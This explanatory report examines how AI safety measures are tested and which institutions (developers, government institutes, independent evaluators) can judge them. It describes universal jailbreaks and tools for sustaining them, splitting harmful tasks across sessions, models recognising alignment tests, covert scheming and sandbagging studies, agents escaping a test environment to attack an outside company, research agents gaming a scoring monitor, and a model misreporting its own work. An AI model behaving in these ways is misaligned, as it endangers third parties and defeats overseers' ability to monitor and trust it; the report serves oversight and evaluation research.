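# Which institutions can judge whether AI safety measures work

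## What it takes to find out whether a safety measure works

An AI safety measure is anything a developer does to reduce a risk from an AI system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use many at once. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, monitor AI agents working on the company's own computers, protect the model files from theft, and write rules about when a model is too risky to release. Measures that act on a system in use, such as refusals and filters, are called safeguards.

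Showing that a safety measure works is different from adopting it, and has drawn more attention as companies promise outside checks. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The work such an evaluator would have to do depends on the measure and on what the evaluator wants to learn about it.

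### Hazard tests and effectiveness tests

A hazard test measures what harm a model could do or tends to do. A tester might check whether a model can break into a company network, or whether it lies to its operator when a lie would help it finish a task. An effectiveness test compares outcomes with and without a safety measure, under conditions like those in which it will be used. A developer who finds that a model can write working attack code knows that the model needs a safeguard, but not whether the safeguard they install will work.

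Companies also assess a model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a process in which company staff first assess what a model can do and then, if it crosses a danger threshold, apply mitigations and assess whether these work well enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also separates claims about capability from claims about safeguards.

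Hazard tests and effectiveness tests can need opposite set-ups. A model that refuses a task looks less capable than it is, so safeguards can hide the abilities a hazard test is meant to measure. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside cyber evaluations of its models run with lowered safeguards for this reason, and do not measure how the public versions behave. An effectiveness test needs the same safeguards that customers will have. A statement that outsiders tested a model before release can therefore refer to a test in which the safety measures were partly switched off.

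Outside evaluators focus mostly on hazard tests. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, gives them detailed guidance on automated capability tests but excludes safeguard testing and human uplift studies. Uplift studies measure how much a model improves people's ability to do a task compared with, say, an internet search. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that outside assessment of mitigations is "comparatively rare".

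### What an effectiveness test needs

Suppose a red team, meaning people who try to make a safety measure fail, sends a hundred dangerous requests to a model protected by a filter and records no useful answers. The filter may have caught every request, the model may have been unable to answer them, or the person grading the replies may have missed the useful ones. The red team can tell these explanations apart only by sending the same requests to a version of the system without the filter, called the comparison arm.

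*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a developer could run such a test. The developer compares the protected assistant with one it has trained to answer every request. The red team attacks the protected assistant, and a grader scores each reply from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's reply). The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent on evasion.

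The developer then estimates how likely novices are to cause large-scale harm with no assistant, with the unprotected assistant, and with the protected one. The safeguards' effect is the drop in risk from the unprotected assistant to the protected one. The protected assistant may still add risk compared with having no assistant, and that added risk can stay large even when the safeguards prevent a lot of harm. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer, so they provide a test design but no results from a real product.

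A comparison arm is no use if the test questions are unsuitable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that existing sets of misuse questions are too easy to show how much a strong model adds to what an attacker could do anyway, and that models rarely refuse them. With such questions, the protected and unprotected versions give much the same answers however good the safeguard is. A null result, meaning no detectable effect, would then mostly reflect the choice of questions.

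Test conditions also matter. Measurement specialists use the term external validity for whether a test's results carry over to the world outside it. For a safeguard, the relevant conditions include the attacker's skill, time, money and software. OpenAI gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past safeguards on many different requests. They then used a coding agent to build a tool that kept the pattern in place over long exchanges and applied it to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed requests into a chat window would have judged the same safeguards to be stronger. OpenAI adds that a tester with a far bigger budget than any real attacker can overstate the danger.

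Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but according to OpenAI, Apollo found signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of those runs, compared with 0% in the comparison runs. This makes it hard to test a measure that aims to change a model's inclinations, since the model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

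Attackers also adapt to the safety measure. Someone whose request fails will rephrase it, split it up, or look for advice online, so testing against a fixed list of old attacks mainly shows whether the developer has prepared for that list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that defences tested only on fixed attack sets should not count as robust, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defences. Attackers keep adapting after release, so the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to plan regular reassessments, and under Clymer and colleagues' scheme the red team keeps looking for vulnerabilities while the product is on the market.

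### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer builds a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. A red team makes 300 attempts to get dangerous help from the model. All 300 succeed without the filter, and none succeeds with it.

Assume for now that every attempt has the same unknown chance p of getting past the filter, and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all 300 fail is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

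(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives this formula for any number of cases n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so the answer is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

So if real attackers make 10,000 similar attempts, up to about 100 could succeed. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the red team can't rule out 100 on this evidence. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 attempts without the filter failing once, and with biological weapons even one success might be too many.

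Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review such trials, pairs it with a check on how thorough the methods for detecting the bad outcome were. That check applies just as well here, because if the grader cannot recognise a useful laboratory protocol in a bland-looking answer, the red team will record all 300 attempts as blocked even if some succeeded.

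The larger problem is that real attackers violate both assumptions. They learn from their own and other people's earlier attempts, so the attempts are not independent and the chance of success changes. Suppose the filter has one weak spot, and each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting it until someone discovers it. That rate is one-twentieth of the 1% bound, and the filter would pass the 300-attempt test about 86% of the time. After release, someone hits the weak spot after 2,000 attempts on average and posts the trick on a forum. If half of the remaining 8,000 attempts copy the trick and it keeps working, about 4,000 attacks succeed, forty times as many as the rule of three seemed to allow.

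The attempts in a test may also depend on one another. If the 300 attempts were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and all wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, then the red team has only 30 independent observations and the bound is close to 10%. It may also be unclear what counts as an attempt. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* reports that attackers can break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions, and that this easily defeats existing defences and detectors. A filter that checks one request at a time could stop all 300 open attacks and still miss this kind entirely.

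The effort curves that Clymer and colleagues propose better account for learning. If a red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak in the fortieth hour, the curve stays flat until then and rises sharply afterwards, and the developer can ask whether real attackers would persist that long. The method still depends on who does the attacking, and Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, with competitive resources and a real incentive to win.

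None of this counts the harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake. A filter that blocked everything would also stop 300 attacks out of 300. Suppose that a product receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that the filter stops every attack along with 0.5% of the harmless requests. It then blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day. If human reviewers read every blocked request, about 98% of what they read is harmless, presumably including requests from biology students and vaccine researchers. Complaints from these users give the developer a reason to loosen the filter, and the original 300 attempts would then no longer show how well it works. An effectiveness test therefore needs a large sample of ordinary traffic as well as attacks.

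### Four kinds of measure

A filter is easy to test because anyone with an account can attack it and count what gets through. Customers never interact with many other safety measures. It makes sense to sort safety measures by what a tester needs to examine them, because those needs vary so much.

Product safeguards include refusals, filters, identity checks and account bans. A tester can examine them largely from outside, with black-box access, which means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. The tester still needs some help from the developer, who usually holds the version without safeguards that is needed for comparison. A red team also needs some cooperation to keep working after the system would have banned it. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling red-teamers when a ban would have happened and adding a time penalty to their score.

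Outside testing shows much less about whether changes to training work. A developer may alter the training data or method so that a model deceives less often, or knows less about pathogens. An outside tester can see how the finished model behaves, but to find out how much of that behaviour the change produced, the tester needs two models whose training differed only in that change. Only the developer can make such a pair at the frontier, and outsiders who make one from smaller models have to argue that the result carries over to frontier models. With refusal training, for example, anyone can test whether a product refuses, but finding out what the training contributed requires the pair of models.

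Internal monitoring and security includes the systems that watch a company's own AI agents and the controls on who can copy a model. Testing the public product reveals almost nothing about these, and Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may use some dangerous systems only in-house. A tester has to be inside the company to read the logs and, preferably, to stage a drill in which an agent misbehaves on purpose, to see whether anyone notices. One option is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with continuing access to its systems and people. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked all frontier companies to accept such evaluators and let them examine oversight and operations as well as models.

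Decision rules set the thresholds at which a company has promised to add protections or hold a model back, and specify who decides. A tester can't assess these rules by attacking them, and needs both records and interviews, since the Frontier Model Forum itself concedes that documentation shows intended designs rather than how things run in practice. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, which people may leave out of the minutes. A controlled comparison is impossible because nobody can run the same company with and without the rule. The nearest substitute is probably to look for occasions when the rule conflicted with the launch schedule and check which one the company followed. If a rule has never delayed anything, an outsider can't easily tell whether it was never needed or never applied.

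### Who could do the testing, and how to compare them

Five kinds of institution could carry out some of this work. Developers have the models, the records and the unprotected versions, and already assess their own measures. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Independent evaluators and auditors work outside both developers and government. Evaluators test models or review safety claims, while auditors use non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Academic and policy researchers study the measures and develop test methods that others can reuse. Insurers, if they cover losses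 from AI, have a financial interest in whether a measure lowers those losses.

Five criteria help in comparing these institutions. The first is access, meaning what a tester may see and use. This ranges from only a model's inputs and outputs (black-box access) to its internals, logs, records and staff. Access also includes the time available for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

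Technical capacity means the skill, staff and computing power to run the test well. A lack of it is especially damaging in an effectiveness test, because a weak red team makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. Weak testers in a hazard test similarly make a model look less dangerous than it is.

An evaluator is independent if it can choose its methods and state its conclusions without the developer's control. An outsider can mostly check the formal side of independence from documents. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for frontier companies not to own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations that evaluate them, and for no payment to depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control.

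Practical independence is harder to establish, because it depends on whether the evaluator can annoy the company without serious consequences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But NPR quotes METR's disclosure that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's separate standard for evaluators, partly because it cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing present evaluations. An evaluator that meets every formal condition can still suspect that a harsh report will end its access. The problem gets worse as tests need more from the company, so it is worst for tests of internal monitoring and decision rules, and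 mildest for tests of a product that anyone can buy.

A tester has a conflict of interest when it or its staff have a stake in a particular answer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points to small assessors that depend financially on the companies they assess, and Bak-Coleman points to pending job offers. Conflicts of interest overlap with a lack of independence, but an independent tester can have them too. For example, a professor who invents a defence and then tests it may owe nothing to any AI company but still strongly want the defence to succeed.

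The last criterion is the incentive to publish unfavourable results. Some institutions gain readers or standing when they find that a measure fails or makes no difference, while others lose a client. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators report at least their methods, the uncertainty and limits of their results, and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator could do this for every test it publishes and still withhold the tests with unfavourable results.

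## The case for developers testing their own measures

Testing a change to training requires two frontier models that differ only in that change, and only developers can make them. Developers also have the ordinary traffic needed to count a filter's mistakes, and the logs that show what happened when a measure failed. The case for letting them test their own measures rests on these practical advantages and doesn't assume that they are more honest or careful than other testers.

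The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" what companies do internally, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them. It says outsiders can check a company's own tests, try different methods, and supply expertise the company lacks. It adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

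The Forum's members are the companies whose work is at issue, so they have an interest in this division of labour. Still, a company could accept it and also let an outside evaluator block a release. The position only rules out having the company stop testing and wait for someone else's verdict. The same report also makes a good argument for outside checks, which is that outsiders who rerun a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in how the company ran a test or bias in how it scored the answers.

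### Tests that need the developer's equipment

Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker would, to see whether it could be made dangerous in biology or hacking. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results but not to repeat the work, because, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), such experiments need infrastructure and skills that are uncommon outside major AI labs. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of the assessors' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This was a hazard test, but the same argument for in-house testing applies to any test of a safety measure that involves retraining a large model.

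Outsiders also have very little access to containment, the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and network barriers that keep a model off the internet during training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The comparison case is trivial, because a model with no barriers can simply go online. The hard part is getting access to unreleased models and the computing clusters they run on.

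A developer can also act on what it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused work on its research clusters if it let frontier models run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, and later allowed some of that work to resume under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task) on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to attack its own research environments and extend its monitoring. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

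OpenAI then replayed the record of the July attack through the new monitoring system, which raised an alarm well before the point where the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Only the company could have run that test, but it shows only that the system catches an attack its designers already knew about.

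### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI and Apollo Research published a fuller effectiveness test in September 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals the developer didn't intend. The measure, deliberative alignment, teaches a model written rules, in this case against deceiving people or acting covertly, and trains it to reason about them before it acts. OpenAI trained versions of its models o3 and o4-mini this way, and the researchers compared them with the same models before the training.

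Scheming is hard to observe, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their 26 evaluations covered more than 180 environments and differed a lot from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in both.

It's less clear what caused the reduction. The models often wrote in their reasoning that someone was probably testing their alignment, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. So they couldn't rule out that the training worked partly by making the models better at noticing tests. If so, the trained o3 would act covertly more than 0.4% of the time in ordinary use, but the results don't show how much more.

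Apollo could have measured the 13% without OpenAI's help, since o3 was already on sale, but only OpenAI could make the second version of o3. An outsider with ideas about how models cheat and a developer willing to train a model for the study could learn more together than separately.

### Ten failures, and a contest with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (here meaning going along with a user's mistaken belief). AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came up with the methods. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small open model with it for about half an hour, check the score and try again, for up to 48 hours.

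The comparison arm was the same small model before the training. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

For example, if a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

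The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The share was lowest for sycophancy and highest for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported in March that another automated agent from Anthropic's fellows program lowered failure rates for sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

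Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the researchers had up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. The 20% seems to be an average over the human ideas, since Chen and colleagues chart at least one that closed about half.

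They don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents did so repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it probably overstates how well the method works. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result.

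Most of this work didn't need a frontier developer, because the small models and the code are public. The exception is an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours devising training data that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

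The 72% may be more useful, because it estimates how much a company's alignment training changed a product that people use. Nobody outside Anthropic has the early version needed to calculate it. But the estimate comes from an automated audit of ten chosen failures, and the 65% is even weaker evidence because Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its result on that same audit. Chen and colleagues add that such tests are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that they didn't check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

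### When two developers tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The evaluations covered jailbreaks, sycophancy, made-up facts and scheming, among other things. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

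The exercise tested the models' behaviour, not safety measures. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, which is appropriate when testing for hazards. The jailbreak tests came closest to testing a measure, since they targeted the refusals that each company had trained into its models. But neither company had a version of the other's model without that training for comparison.

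A rival at least has the skill to run such tests and no stake in the other company's release. It has an interest in the other company looking bad, but readers may find that easier to allow for than a company's interest in looking good. For the exercise to test effectiveness, each company would have had to give a competitor a model without some of its safety training, and it's not obvious that either would agree.

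### Risk reports and safety cases

Developers now make many of their claims about effectiveness in long documents that combine test results with argument. A risk report sets out the risk that a company's models pose given the measures in place. A safety case goes further and argues that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) bases their use in AI on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A company would then owe an explanation even if critics had not proved its system dangerous.

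Either document can contain effectiveness tests, but it doesn't have to. A company can rely entirely on hazard tests to argue that its model is too weak to help with a biological weapon. It can also describe its monitoring in detail without showing that it catches anything. A reader who wants to know whether a measure works has to look for a test that compares results with and without it.

The companies also mostly approve these arguments themselves. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists who reviews such decisions: Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, internal councils at Google DeepMind, and an advisory group and a board committee at OpenAI. Outsiders sometimes take part too, as when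 METR reviews a risk report.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the practice to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

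*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team argues that its measures for alignment, containment and monitoring are good enough. Another team member then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify the argument. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

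The proposal also addresses models' ability to recognise tests, which made the anti-scheming results hard to interpret. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the proposal calls for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block a run. It also notes that the guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training. By November, OpenAI had announced that it was using safety cases and evaluating both models and safeguards at each stage, from training to public release.

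The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list but doubted that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff each a veto, so that the power to stop a run isn't held by one level of management. That worry seems fair, because the written dissent can stop a run only if a few executives are willing to act on it.

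### The tester sets the threshold

A company that tests its own safety measures decides what counts as a pass, chooses which results to publish, and earns money when the product ships. Its tests can still be accurate, because the company will suffer if a measure fails in public and so has good reason to find out whether it works. The company has much less reason to tell anyone when a test goes badly. On this view, the conflict of interest is mainly a reason to doubt what companies publish, and less a reason to doubt what they learn privately.

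Events at OpenAI suggest that commercial pressure can affect the private testing too. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times, 2026) reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees warned top executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security protocols followed. The Times saw the messages, but its reporting relies partly on anonymous staff.

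David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, and later resigned. He wrote in an essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that OpenAI and its competitors "aren't being nearly careful enough". His main complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, is that OpenAI fixes problems only after they emerge. The August pause fits that description because, although it was expensive and thorough, it came a month after the attack.

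The best counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the model's planned release in September 2026 because the company's staff found problems in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, credits OpenAI for both the decision and announcing it.

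OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weak evidence of what it would do with a model that was dangerous but very good for business. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the decision as a normal part of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI also still had a new model to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The tests had a limit too. They compared two successive models, so they could show that the newer one behaved worse but not which safety measure had failed.

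Anthropic's February 2026 policy change concerns what happens after a test. Early safety policies set conditions for halting development if a company's mitigations were insufficient, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. Anthropic made such a pledge and later removed it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

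The change didn't affect Anthropic's ability to measure its safeguards, but a bad result no longer commits the company to stopping, and Anthropic could make that change on its own. In its defence, it made the change openly, and a careful company's decision to stop may not make anyone safer if careless rivals carry on. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it described as independent of any safety incident, so it was still willing to slow down without the pledge.

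Internal testing also depends on staff who feel able to report bad results. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had co-led its safety cases program. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the freedom to raise concerns and work closely with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism, and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to use that freedom. They deny working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. The letter gives only their side, but whoever was right, colleagues who are unsure what might get them fired will probably soften their dissent.

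Laws have started to affect what companies document. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's and the EU's new rules for advanced AI, but its own Preparedness Framework still defines how it manages the most serious risks. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. To measure capability, they suggest starting with perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

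The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that the perplexity figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence leaves open who would enforce them and what part governments would play.

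## The case for government institutes

A government institute doesn't profit from model releases, so it has no sales to lose by reporting that a safeguard failed. Two institutes already test frontier developers' safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the country's science department, and says it works to "develop and test risk mitigations". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the federal standards agency NIST. In 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

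### What a state can bring to a test

Anyone who tests a filter for questions about nuclear weapons has to know which answers would help someone build a weapon, and states keep much of that knowledge secret. Anthropic built such a filter with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the project combined the government's expertise in the subject with the company's technical skill. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, early data suggests that the filter works well on real conversations. The government helped build the filter but the company assessed it, so the project is better evidence of the government's knowledge than of its ability to judge whether safety measures work.

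Test results can be dangerous. A red team that finds a reliable way past a biological weapons filter has produced something an attacker would want. Government staff can hold security clearances and work in secure facilities, so a company may show them material it wouldn't send to a university.

A public institute can also attack many companies' products with the same team and methods. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Developers mostly test their own systems, though OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's that summer.

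Governments have a stake in the industry, even if they don't sell the models. NIST describes the scientists at CAISI, the US institute, as working "to protect American AI innovations". The institute took its present name in June 2025, and a later update to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that the institute's mission now extends beyond safety to American leadership in standards, national security and innovation. This stake wouldn't stop CAISI from finding weaknesses in a filter, but it might matter more if CAISI found that a leading American product was much less safe than a foreign one.

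### When to test and when to delegate

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked which AI tests a government should run itself. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU. These covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

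An audit involves developing a method, collecting evidence and judging that evidence, and different bodies can do each part. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only judges the auditors.

Their logic for choosing an auditor has three steps:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the risk is uncertain, if outsiders could suffer serious harm, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints. Companies should choose their own auditors only where people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
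2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. If there are many audits to do and none requires sensitive information, private firms can do them.
3. Match the auditor to the answers. A less efficient public body may still be the right choice for a small number of critical audits.

For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in adversarial tests that concern national security and need more than black-box access. Private firms could handle standard benchmarks and most audits of governance and security, under public oversight. By this logic, a government team should attack a biological weapons filter with access to the unprotected model for comparison, while a private auditor could check whether a company followed its own release rules. It is less clear who should assess internal monitoring of AI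 agents. This resembles the security work that Stein and colleagues would mostly delegate to private firms, but a list of ways to evade the monitor is very sensitive, and they make an exception for some security audits.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of auditing staff for the public role, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. They reached this figure by scaling the staff of other regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, estimated at $25 billion in 2024, and they call it a rough first approximation.

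The framework's main weakness is that it describes who audits what in other industries without measuring whether those audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's risks. Their scoring also doesn't settle how much AI auditing governments should do themselves. Each score is an average of factors such as uncertainty, potential harm and market concentration, on a scale from 1 to 3, and AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Cybersecurity for power grids scores 1.86 and cybersecurity for nuclear plants 2.66. A government could delegate most of the auditing if it believes the low estimate for AI, but should do much of it itself if it believes the high one.

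### What the institutes found with OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2025, both companies described their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the more exact figures. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

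AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. AISI could also have individual protections switched off to see how the others performed. Few outsiders get this much of the access needed to test whether safeguards work.

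AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its filters. OpenAI doesn't say how long these changes took or whether it fixed every problem.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to stop jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it also supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the filters' live scores. The institutes found problems before and after release. Anthropic restructured the safeguards after one universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. Anthropic doesn't say how many problems the institutes found in total or how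 long the repairs took.

OpenAI reports that by the end of their work together, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. This inference is reasonable, but AISI worked with account bans disabled and didn't observe how attackers cope with them. Neither company published how often the same attacks succeeded before and after the repairs.

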